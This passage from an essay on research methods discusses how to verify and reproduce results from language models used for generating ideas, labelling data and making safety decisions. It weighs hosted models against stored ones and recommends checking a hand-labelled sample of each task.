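Matching the requirements to how a result will be used answers much of this objection. Saving prompts and responses takes very little effort, and almost nothing else is needed when a model is only suggesting ideas. Hand-checking a sample takes far less work than labelling the whole dataset, although it's pointless if the model adds nothing to the hand labels. For safety decisions, an independent measurement is better protection than a person's signature, because it provides information that neither the person nor the model had. Ferreira da Silva and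 colleagues also want benchmarks to report how much effort verification takes, which would show when a check isn't worth doing.

A second objection is that reproducibility rules favour weaker models. If a journal required identical output, researchers would have to use models they can store and run themselves, even when a hosted model gives better answers. This is a good argument against requiring identical output for every study, but researchers can meet the distributional standard with a hosted model while it remains available.

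When a model is used for ideas, its answers don't need to be reproducible. If a hosted model suggests a new catalyst once and never produces that suggestion again, other chemists can still make the catalyst and measure how well it works. A mathematical proof is just as valid if the model that wrote it no longer exists. In both cases, the evidence is something other people can check without the model.

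Labels are different because the model's output is itself the data. A smaller model that can be stored isn't always worse at a particular labelling task, as RoBERTa's results on the congressional tweets showed. A researcher can compare models on a hand-checked sample from the actual task before giving up either accuracy or reproducibility.

The conflict is most serious for safety decisions that rely on a hosted model. A laboratory might have to repeat hundreds of tests each time the provider updates the model, and may not know when an update happens. If it can't keep repeating the tests, a stored model with a known error rate is the better choice, even if the hosted one scores higher on average.
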